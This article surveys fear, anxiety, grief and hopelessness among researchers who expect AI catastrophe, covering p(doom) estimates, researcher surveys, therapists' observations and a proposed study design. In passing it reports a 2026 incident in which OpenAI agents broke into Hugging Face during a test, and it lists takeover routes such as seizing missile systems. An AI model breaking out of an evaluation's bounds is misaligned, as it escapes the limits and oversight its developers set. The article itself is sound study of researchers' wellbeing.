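# Existential dread and grief among researchers who expect AI catastrophe

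## What researchers fear and the words for what they feel

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence think it likely that AI will kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its future, perhaps within their lifetimes. In essays, interviews and a few small surveys, AI safety researchers (anyone whose technical or policy work aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI) describe responding to this belief with fear, numbness, grief and a sense that nothing they do will matter. Psychologists have barely studied them as a group, so much of what anyone can say about their state of mind comes from research on people in comparable situations, such as the relatives of dying patients.

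The fear stems from the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it directly. They adjust it until its behaviour looks right, then infer from that behaviour what it has learned. If they infer wrongly about a weak system, somebody can catch and fix the mistake. Researchers worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because its makers could not follow much of what it did and might not be able to correct or stop it if its aims were wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) lists routes to disaster that include bioweapons, the loss of power and water supplies, and the takeover of missile systems. Researchers also count as a disaster an outcome in which people survive but never regain control, which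 they call disempowerment.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from present models remained low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Some of these researchers have worked for years on preventing the end of the world. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said it was "literally my day job to think about how to stop that", as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports.

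### Reading a p(doom) figure

Researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Two people who both say 20% may still disagree sharply, because each may have a different event, time frame, or set of conditions in mind.

Sources define the feared event differently. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines doom as extinction only. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers more outcomes. The definition can change the estimate a great deal. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a 12% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of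 the century, defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance to extinction by the same date.

Estimates with different deadlines are also hard to compare. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 comes to about 0.3% a year, or 3% over the next ten years. A 20% chance within ten years comes to about 2.2% a year, roughly seven times as much. The risk probably isn't constant, but the gap is large enough that it would remain under quite different assumptions. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts uses several wordings, one of which sets a limit of a hundred years.

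Secondhand accounts also misstate researchers' timelines. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times changed this to "this decade" in the summary at the top of its article, and Shendruk says he predicted it by 2030. Both versions shorten the period from ten years to about four.

Then there are conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risk from superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a claim about what follows if somebody builds the thing, and it leaves open whether anybody will. Ignoring other routes to disaster, the overall figure is a product:

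P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom, given that someone builds it)

A researcher who says 20% may mean only the second factor. If she gives the first an even chance, her overall p(doom) is 10%. Another researcher who says 20% may mean the overall probability. Some people also assume that governments will step in, while others estimate the risk if they don't.

A public event at Harvard shows how hard it is to compare answers even to nearly the same question. The organisers used AI Impacts' wording but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Part of the difference may come from the changed wording, from an audience that had chosen to attend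 an event about AI risk, and from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

### How far the estimates differ

The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results from Portfolio, gives a mean probability of 18.3% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

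Although the median doubled, the mean hardly moved from its 2023 value of 16.2%. People who answer such questions like round numbers, and a modest shift in the middle of the group was probably enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents answered 1% or below and a quarter answered 25% or above. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%.

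It is unclear how well these people represent AI researchers in general. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied. Its researchers suspect that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. Nobody has measured whether many other sceptics declined, which would make the survey figures too high, or whether the missing company employees are more frightened than their academic colleagues, which would make the figures too low.

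A researcher can also give a worrying estimate of the risk without feeling very concerned. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. In October 2026, the outlet Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

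People with a record of accurate forecasting, known as superforecasters, tend to give much lower estimates. Those in the tournament mentioned above, most of whom had no AI expertise, put the chance of AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century at 2.1% and extinction at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, who were all specialists in the subject, put the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

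The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its standing panel about an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. Bloomberg relied on the panel for an article on whether AI will kill everyone. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary, *Bloomberg*, the best answer is that nobody knows, and the second best is "probably not", though the odds remain worryingly high.

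Soares, one of the most pessimistic of the named researchers, calls the literal death of everyone on the planet the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Both spoke in interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which admits that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented among them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, International Business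 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

Critics dispute the reasoning behind the numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and that otherwise it resembles a religious argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in microbiology, particularly doubts the engineered plague scenario, because making a virus depends on getting the sequence, the temperature and the order of steps right, and a single mistake ruins it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick a human into doing the laboratory work. Much of the dispute is over whether the practical obstacles that defeat human plotters would also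 defeat something much smarter, and no experiment on today's systems settles that question. A sizeable minority of AI researchers give high estimates, with a quarter of respondents at 25% or more.

### How the subject came into the open

In late 2021 Yudkowsky publicly told colleagues that the situation looked grim, and in April 2022 his post "Death With Dignity" drew many replies about how to live with such a view. Four years later newspapers were covering the fear. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes a letter, signed that month by more than 1,250 AI researchers, asking the US government to help slow AI development. OpenAI temporarily paused training a powerful model. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that executives who sound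 sensible in the press express fear in private. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Advice for people frightened by AI had been circulating for years by then. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) is the fullest early collection, and was expanded in April 2023 after a year of rapid progress in AI. Scammell and DivineMango gathered essays from the online forums where alignment researchers write. They wanted to help readers reach a wellbeing that would hold even if the probability of solving alignment dropped to zero. The essays contradict one another. John Wentworth treats the size of the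 problem as a reason for excitement, while Anna Salamon warns against burning out over an emergency that will last for years. The writer Valentine suspects that much of the discussion is an addictive way of not feeling bodily pain, and Yudkowsky defends sadness as a rational response to terrible things. Scammell and DivineMango do not choose among these views, because they expect advice that helps one reader to hurt another, and they refer anyone in crisis to a professional. The collection is good evidence that people wanted help, but it does not show how many did or which advice worked.

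### Telling the feelings apart

In everyday speech, people use the same words for several different states, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The definitions come from general psychology and psychiatry and weren't written for AI researchers. A hypothetical researcher who has a small daughter and a p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, of 40% can illustrate how the states differ.

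Anxiety is tense apprehension about a possible threat. A researcher's anxiety might climb in the week before a company announces a new model, so that she sleeps badly, snaps at colleagues, and feels better once the release turns out to be dull. If the alarm no longer subsided and she kept scanning for danger, checking her phone at three in the morning for news from the labs, a clinician would call this hypervigilance. Existential dread varies less from week to week. It is a persistent fear of the end of oneself, one's loved ones and humanity together. It might come over her while she is reading her child a picture book at bedtime, when she realizes there may be nobody left even to remember the child. She can't ease this fear with the thought that others will carry on, as many people do with the ordinary fear of death.

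Anticipatory grief is grief that comes before an expected loss. Families often feel it in the months after a terminal diagnosis. A researcher might cry at her nephew's graduation because she does not expect to see her daughter's. Hopelessness is the expectation that nothing one can do will improve matters. A hopeless researcher might let a grant deadline pass because she cannot think of a result that would change anything. A high p(doom) does not by itself make someone hopeless. A researcher at 10% who is certain her work is useless may be more hopeless than a colleague at 80% who keeps working because she believes she can shift the odds a little.

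Derealisation is a form of dissociation in which the world feels unreal or distant. A researcher standing in a supermarket queue might feel as if the shelves and the other shoppers were a stage set. She still knows the shop is real, which distinguishes derealisation from psychosis. Many healthy people have short spells of derealisation when exhausted or badly frightened.

None of these states is an illness in itself. Before diagnosing a disorder, clinicians ask how long the trouble has lasted, whether the person can control it, and how it affects daily life. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires excessive worry about a number of things, on most days for at least six months, which the person finds hard to control. The person must also have symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep, and marked distress or difficulty in working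 and living. One terrible week after a colleague's resignation letter is far too short to qualify. A researcher who has slept badly since spring, worries as helplessly about her health and her rent as about AI, and has stopped going to the office may well meet the criteria. But a clinician who puts the chance of extinction close to zero and a patient who puts it at 40% will not easily agree on how much worry is "excessive".

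## How common the distress is

Nobody knows what share of AI safety researchers are anxious, grieving or hopeless, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of them. The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. His respondents worked on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in the field.

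Some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway, so between 60 and 110 people answered each question. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the total as about 80.

### What Greenberg's respondents reported

Greenberg's team showed respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six. Trouble switching off after work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. About a third reported loneliness, 29% hopelessness or depression, 28% difficulties in their relationships, and 22% fear of death, whether their own or other people's. Just over half (52%) said these challenges made them at least moderately less effective,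 and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

The most common complaints could come from people in any demanding job. Even the 54% with anxiety or worry may include people who are mostly worried about a deadline. Fear of death is closer to existential dread, but it was less common, and rarer still without prompting. Only about 9% of respondents brought it up when asked to describe their challenges in their own words. Loneliness and relationship trouble were also mentioned less often in these answers, by about 13% for the two together. A list reminds people of problems they have but seldom think about, while people answering an open question tend to mention whatever troubles them most, so death was among the first things that came to mind for perhaps one respondent in ten.

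Greenberg combined hopelessness and depression in a single item because they often occur together. This makes the 29% hard to interpret, because it would include both a researcher who sleeps well and enjoys her friends but can't see how her research could change anything, and a colleague who can't get out of bed.

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, though Greenberg did not give a figure. When asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something, he said that people can struggle a good deal without having either disorder. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout, and another wrote that they almost never felt "I did enough today", though neither remark would be enough for a diagnosis.

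Some respondents said their anxiety had fallen once they started doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that the question about the work's effect on their mental health had no option for an improvement, and described hopelessness as a serious problem that the work had largely resolved. The answers to that question therefore overstate the average harm by an unknown amount. The respondents' accounts suggest that a person may become frightened when she first takes the risk seriously and then calm down when she is hired to work on it.

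### Who answered

Clearer Thinking advertised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The organization told readers that the survey was about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems, so people in distress may well have been more likely to respond than their contented colleagues.

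A preference of that kind can distort the results a great deal. Suppose that anxious people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. If 28% of the whole group were anxious, the survey would still find 54%:

(3 × 0.28) / (3 × 0.28 + 0.72) ≈ 0.54

If anxious people were only twice as likely to answer, a true rate of 37% would produce the same result. Nobody knows the real ratio. The survey could also understate the distress, since an exhausted person may not have the energy for a questionnaire, and someone who left the field in despair may no longer read the forum. The notice invited people who had left such work, but it is unclear how many of them saw it.

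The small sample adds further uncertainty. Even if the 80 people had been chosen at random, the 54% result would be compatible with a true figure from about 43% to 65%, and the 22% for fear of death with one from about 13% to 31%.

The notice also invited people who work on climate change, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. The published percentages pool all the causes, including distress about the suffering of farmed animals, so AI safety researchers could be better or worse off than the average respondent. The survey is good evidence that many people in these fields struggle, but it can't reliably establish the exact proportion of AI safety researchers who do.

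### Lonely and unsure in Australia and New Zealand

A smaller survey covered AI safety alone. A community organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people, for about an hour each, to find out what was holding back their careers. He used the interviews to list 15 barriers and two signs of poor mental health, then asked 37 people how much each one affected them. Only 17 of the 37 already worked in AI safety, while the other 20 hoped to.

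Thirty-six people answered the question about feeling lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. Two said they always felt that way, 12 often, 12 sometimes, seven rarely and three never. In total, 72% felt that way at least sometimes, and 39% often or always. Greenberg's 32% for loneliness came from a box that people either ticked or left blank, so the difference between the two surveys may be due to wording.

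On the other mental health question, about 83% of respondents reported at least sometimes experiencing "negative emotions" in pursuing their careers. The question's examples were low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, so the figure does not specifically measure dread about AI. Someone who thought extinction quite unlikely could answer "always" because of repeated job rejections.

The rest of the survey makes that reading plausible. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (no effect) to 5 (extreme effect). A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.11, followed by a lack of mentorship, at 3.03. The organiser recalled that many of the interviews had been rather sad. He also warned that he was not a trained social scientist. His questions were meant to help him run a community group, and they did not cover fear of extinction.

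### What therapists see

Therapists can describe problems that tick-box surveys miss. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, set out six recurring ones in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023), illustrating each with a fictionalised client.

Alex works at a start-up that is trying to slow ageing. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, to bring either doom or utopia, so he decides his job is pointless and quits. He also wonders whether to keep flossing his teeth. Bella is troubled because nobody can tell her when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it. Chang works on AI safety far from the cities where most of his colleagues live, and when he talks about alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are politely curious at best. Dmitry,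 a student, thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can no longer work on it. Ezra believes he is not clever enough to contribute, applies anyway, and is rejected everywhere. Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments for the danger convincing but sees eminent colleagues dismiss them, and wonders whether she is overreacting.

Only Alex's and Bella's troubles are mainly about what AGI will do. Ezra would feel much the same in any field with too many applicants, and many people in medicine and politics have problems like Dmitry's. When a reader objected that he had all six problems without working on AI safety, Ivanov agreed that they were not unique to the field, but said he saw them much more often in clients who worked in it than in his other clients.

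A couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risk described a typical course to 80,000 Hours. Some people feel a kind of high when they first take the ideas seriously, because they have learned something important and may be able to help. Later they live in a low-grade state of emergency, constantly checking the news and feeling unable to rest. After some years, bursts of intense work may alternate with collapse. Some clients lose hope when the problem turns out to be harder than they thought, and a few come to feel that nothing matters.

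These therapists also hear about damage to friendships. Outsiders may think a client is in a cult, but quarrels with people inside the field can hurt just as much. Old friends may fall out when one considers a safety job at a leading AI company and the other believes such companies are bringing the disaster closer. Clients also struggle with decisions such as whether to have children or save for retirement.

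A therapist's caseload cannot show how common this distress is. Suppose two fields each have 1,000 researchers. In the first, 50 feel hopeless and all of them seek therapy. In the second, 500 feel hopeless but only 50 of them seek therapy. A therapist who treated every client from both fields would see 50 hopeless people from each, although hopelessness is ten times as common in the second.

Ivanov's comparison with his other clients has the same problem. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, by Meindertsma and Ivanov, introduces him as both a therapist and an independent researcher on AI governance. A researcher who loses sleep over AI has good reason to choose a therapist who knows the field, while a colleague going through a divorce can go to almost any therapist. His AI safety clients would therefore have more AI-related troubles than his other clients even if most of the field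 were content. The same applies to the therapists 80,000 Hours consulted. The sequence they describe, from excitement through alarm to burnout, is a reasonable guess about how the distress develops, but nobody has followed a group of new researchers to see how many go through it.

### Insecure jobs or the fear of extinction

Shortly after Greenberg's results came out, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over what they meant. One commenter, Bene, suspected that AI safety had simply recreated the conditions of a stressful academic career, with its long hours, competition for status and uncertain prospects. He wrote that people in the field might prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their work because that explanation is more flattering.

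He supported this with figures on young academics, which he had asked GPT, an AI model, to compile:

| Greenberg's respondents | Academics, in Bene's comparison |
|---|---|
| 68% had trouble switching off from work | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their five main concerns |
| 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety |
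| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The figures of 17% for anxiety and 24% for depression match the published meta-analysis they come from. The comparison says the meta-analysis covers nine studies, which is true only of the anxiety estimate, since the depression estimate pools 16. Bene's list also includes a much higher rate of anxiety symptoms among postdocs, 39.3%, credited to a poll by the journal Nature. The meta-analysis is a safer basis for comparison because it combines many samples and counts people whose symptoms passed a set threshold.

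Most rows of the table compare different things. A PhD student may rank work–life balance among her main concerns and still stop thinking about work most evenings. The Berlin figure dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, when loneliness was widespread. Greenberg's 45% includes both people considering a shorter working week and people considering leaving research, which is a much bigger step.

The depression row is the most misleading because its two similar figures measure different things. Of Greenberg's respondents, 29% ticked a box for feeling hopeless or depressed, while 24% of PhD students passed a threshold on a symptom questionnaire. On formal measures, Greenberg found few people with a disorder. Taken at face value, this suggests his respondents may be in better health than the average PhD student, but passing a threshold on a questionnaire is easier than meeting the full criteria for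 a disorder.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same resemblance. She argued that academia is hard on people because it pays badly and trains far more PhDs than it can employ, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety researchers have fewer ordinary troubles but are just as distressed, something else must be adding to their distress, and the prospect of catastrophe is the obvious candidate. This argument is sound if the rates of distress really are similar and jobs in AI safety really are more secure.

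Bene disputed the claim about jobs. He cited a 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time equivalent posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though this is probably an undercount. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. Many of these fellowships last five months or less, and fellows must then apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Of 647 people who had completed such programmes, about a fifth had done more than one.

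He also described what happened to participants in MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers that once accepted about 15% of applicants and now takes between 4% and 7%. MATS tracked only one group, of 18 people, after a further period of funded research. Five months later, three of them (17%) were unemployed and three had found work at an established organisation. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well, but a fellow may not know where next month's income will come from, while a postdoc usually knows where next year's will.

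This is good evidence that many newcomers have insecure jobs, but it does not show that insecurity causes their distress. We can also infer little from it about senior researchers with permanent posts at large AI companies, some of whom are among the most frightened people in the field.

The case for a separate burden rests mostly on descriptions. *Knowing too much alone*, an essay on the strain of this work, compares it to climate anxiety, which some researchers consider closer to pre-traumatic stress than to workplace burnout. Pre-traumatic stress is distress about a terrible event that has not yet happened. The essay adds that people who work on AI risk may expect ridicule before they have tried to explain what is bothering them. An AI safety researcher who tells her parents that she may not live to fifty may have to defend the claim before they comfort her, whereas a PhD student whose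 experiment has failed can expect some sympathy from hers.

People who expect AI catastrophe can suffer from that belief even if they work outside the field. Replying to Ivanov, one parent wrote that he had learned how serious the threat was only after his second child was born. He was not a researcher and could see no way to help, yet he could not stop feeling responsible for what his children might go through. Job insecurity in the field cannot explain his distress. His case alone cannot show how much such fear adds for the average researcher, but it makes it hard to believe that job insecurity fully explains researchers' distress.

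### A study that could separate the causes

Surveying more people once would not show how much of the distress comes from beliefs about AI and how much from insecure work, because the beliefs can lead people into insecure work. An engineer who expects catastrophe within ten years may leave a permanent job for a three-month fellowship. When she later lies awake over the rent, her belief about AI is part of the reason. Mood may also affect belief, with a depressed researcher giving a higher p(doom) than she would in a better month.

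A better study would follow the same people for two years or so and question them every three months. Each time they would state their p(doom) for a fixed event and date, say how many months of funding they had left, and complete standard questionnaires such as the GAD-7 for anxiety, which is scored from 0 to 21. In its simplest form, the analysis would estimate

symptoms = usual level + b × p(doom) + c × job insecurity + chance variation

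where the usual level is different for each person. That term takes care of the fact that some people are worriers whatever happens. The number b then shows how much a person's symptoms rise when her own p(doom) rises and her job stays the same, and c shows the effect of her job becoming less secure while her p(doom) stays the same.

Suppose a researcher with two years of funding left sees her anxiety score rise from 6 to 10 after a new model raises her p(doom) from 20% to 40%. The following year her p(doom) is steady, her grant is down to its last month, and her score rises by only one point. If most participants followed this pattern, belief would seem to influence anxiety more than funding does. Bene's view would have more support if scores mainly followed grants. The effects might also multiply, so that fear of catastrophe hurts most when a person is about to lose the job that lets her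 do something about it.

Sudden events would help to separate the causes of distress. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could have raised many researchers' p(doom) in the same week, whatever their contracts. When a funder cancels a grant round, jobs become less secure without any news about AI. Frequent questionnaires around such dates could also show whether p(doom) changes before or after mood does. A comparison group of machine learning postdocs with similar contracts and low p(doom) would show how much distress the working conditions cause on their own.

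No published study appears to have tracked these researchers' distress over two years. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers, so finding enough participants should be possible. Keeping them for two years would be harder. The investigators would have to keep questioning people who left the field, because otherwise everyone who quit in despair would drop out of the data and the remaining participants would seem healthier with every round.

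## How a belief about catastrophe turns into anxiety, numbness and hopelessness

No such study has been run yet, so the best evidence on how the distress develops comes from essays and forum posts by people who have experienced it. These suggest a rough sequence. Someone accepts an argument that AI may destroy humanity, sometimes years before it upsets her. Then something makes the danger vivid, and she becomes anxious, goes numb, or stops seeing the point of anything she might do. Few writers describe every step, and some go through two at once.

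People who publish essays about their feelings aren't a representative sample, and neither are therapists' clients. The writers don't mind strangers knowing that they struggled, and they were well enough to finish a post. The readers who reply to a sad essay are mostly those who recognise themselves in it.

### Accepting the argument

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped to found modern AI, understood the argument that humans could lose control of superhuman machines several years before it frightened him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book on the subject by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He continued to feel good about his work because he expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away, and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent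 that he found it hard to feel threatened.

An employee of an AI safety organisation tells a similar story in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026). One of Yudkowsky's essays alarmed the writer in 2022 but led to little action. Later, even with a job in the field and a p(doom) of 5% to 15%, the writer privately found it ridiculous that an AI might decide to escape from a laboratory during a test.

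Other people feel a thrill when they take the idea seriously. In *Turning 20 in the Probable Pre-Apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025) describes feeling "excitement and horror" as he watched Anthropic's model Claude go from not understanding his homework to solving it easily within a semester. He could build specialised biology software in minutes and finish month-long projects in days. A chart showing that AI systems could complete four-hour tasks both delighted and appalled him, a mixture he calls "hype-dread". The therapists who spoke to 80,000 Hours said the thrill comes before the alarm, but Mahajan felt both at once. A reader about to turn 20 replied that gladness at being alive for such events outweighed any nervousness.

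### What makes the danger vivid

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and its successor, GPT-4, showed clear progress in the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. He changed his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. On the new estimate, his 20-month-old grandson would be between six and 21 when it arrived. Bengio writes that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

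Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to believing that you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb. A student who has never trained a large model can share his fear for a child, but not his fear of having helped cause the disaster. Bengio later said that people block out thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that he did so himself until he wondered whether his children would have a future (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

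Journalists may have oversimplified Bengio's state of mind. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, quoted him in her headline as saying "You could say I feel lost", and the BBC ran a similar headline the same day. Bengio denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else, and says he was describing how hard it is for people to question work on which they have built their identity. His own essay is the safer guide to what he felt.

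*The swarm* describes how its writer became scared after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in resembled a scene the writer had mocked, in which an AI breaks its bounds during an evaluation. The writer now thinks a serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds. But the writer also felt calmer in one way, because they no longer had to reconcile an argument for worry with a gut feeling that nothing so strange could happen.

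A conversation can also trigger distress, even without any news. *Feelings about the end of the world*, an essay by a parent who works among people concerned about AI, mentions a friend who grasped the risk only after talking to someone with a similar family who was badly shaken by it. Another acquaintance was in low spirits for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than they had expected. In nearly all these cases the danger came to seem closer, either because the person expected it sooner or because they pictured a particular child living through it.

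### Worry and the search for an answer

In 2023 a content writer asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had tried ChatGPT, feared for her job and begun reading about AI. An interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, made her wonder whether AI would kill her. She looked for a less bleak view and found a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. At first she suspected she had found a doomsday cult, and she spent a month looking for an article in which most experts expected something milder. The closest she found was a survey with a median estimate of around 5%. By the time she posted, she was spending every free second looking up the estimates of anyone who sounded credible. She compared this to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors.

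Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a tendency to find the possibility of a bad event unbearable, however unlikely it is. Chronic worriers tend to score high on questionnaires that measure it. Learning that the risk is 5% rather than 20% brings such a person little relief, because 5% still isn't zero. The content writer said that she was prone to existential anxiety and had worked herself up over other worst-case scenarios for years, so she probably had this tendency before she began worrying about AI.

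Uncertainty is stressful even for people without this tendency. In 2016 Archy de Berker and colleagues at University College London had volunteers guess whether there was a snake under each rock in a computer game, and gave them a painful electric shock whenever there was. The volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, more so than when a shock was certain. One standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p behaves in the same way:

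uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 when its probability is 50% and about 0.05 when its probability is 5% or 95%. If p(doom) worked like the snake game, a researcher who went from 50% to 95% would become less anxious. That may be part of why *The swarm* describes feeling calmer after accepting a darker view. But a shock in the game is over in a second, and nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for the death of everyone a person loves. A researcher at 95% might well feel less anxiety but more grief.

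Checking for news keeps this kind of anxiety going. The researcher who looks at her phone at three in the morning feels uneasy, checks, finds nothing terrible and relaxes for a few minutes. The relief rewards the checking, so the next time she is uneasy, the urge to check comes sooner. Because she always checks, she never finds out that the unease would have faded by itself. Occasionally she does find something alarming, which persuades her that stopping would be dangerous.

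Much of what psychologists know about checking comes from work on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a 2003 experiment, Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt asked healthy volunteers to check a virtual gas stove repeatedly. The volunteers remembered the last check as accurately as people who had checked something else, but their memory was less vivid and they trusted it less. Someone checking a stove can see whether the gas is off, but the content writer was looking for a fact that no web page contained, since the experts themselves disagreed. Each new estimate gave her another disagreement to resolve. Checking poses a further difficulty for a researcher because following AI news is part of her job. She might ask herself whether anything she could read in the middle of the night would change what she does at work the next day.

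### Numbness and unreality

Clear first-person accounts of derealisation brought on by the fear of AI catastrophe are rare. Scientific American's *When Things Feel Unreal, Is That a Delusion or an Insight?* quotes a former student, Camille, who has had the condition since childhood and feels as if a glass wall separates her from everything else. Her case is unrelated to AI, but her description shows what derealisation can feel like.

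The closest account to derealisation is a reply to Mahajan from a 21-year-old student who had spent much of a semester in an "existential-depressive cycle". The world seemed to be slipping away through the floor, and it felt surreal to have the ordinary gloom of a young person while believing that history had a fairly certain endpoint. The student thought much of this was the usual angst, and the account could equally describe depression. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes a friend who compares life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Everything is normal while he looks ahead, as he does most of the time, but when he looks down, vertigo overwhelms him. Unlike Camille, whose glass shuts the world out, he is disoriented because the danger feels real, which is almost the reverse of derealisation.

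"Derealization" also has another meaning in writing close to the field. *GPT-3 Semantic Derealization* describes how human-written text starts to seem artificial to someone who has spent days talking to language models. The cause is reading too much machine-written prose, not fear of catastrophe.

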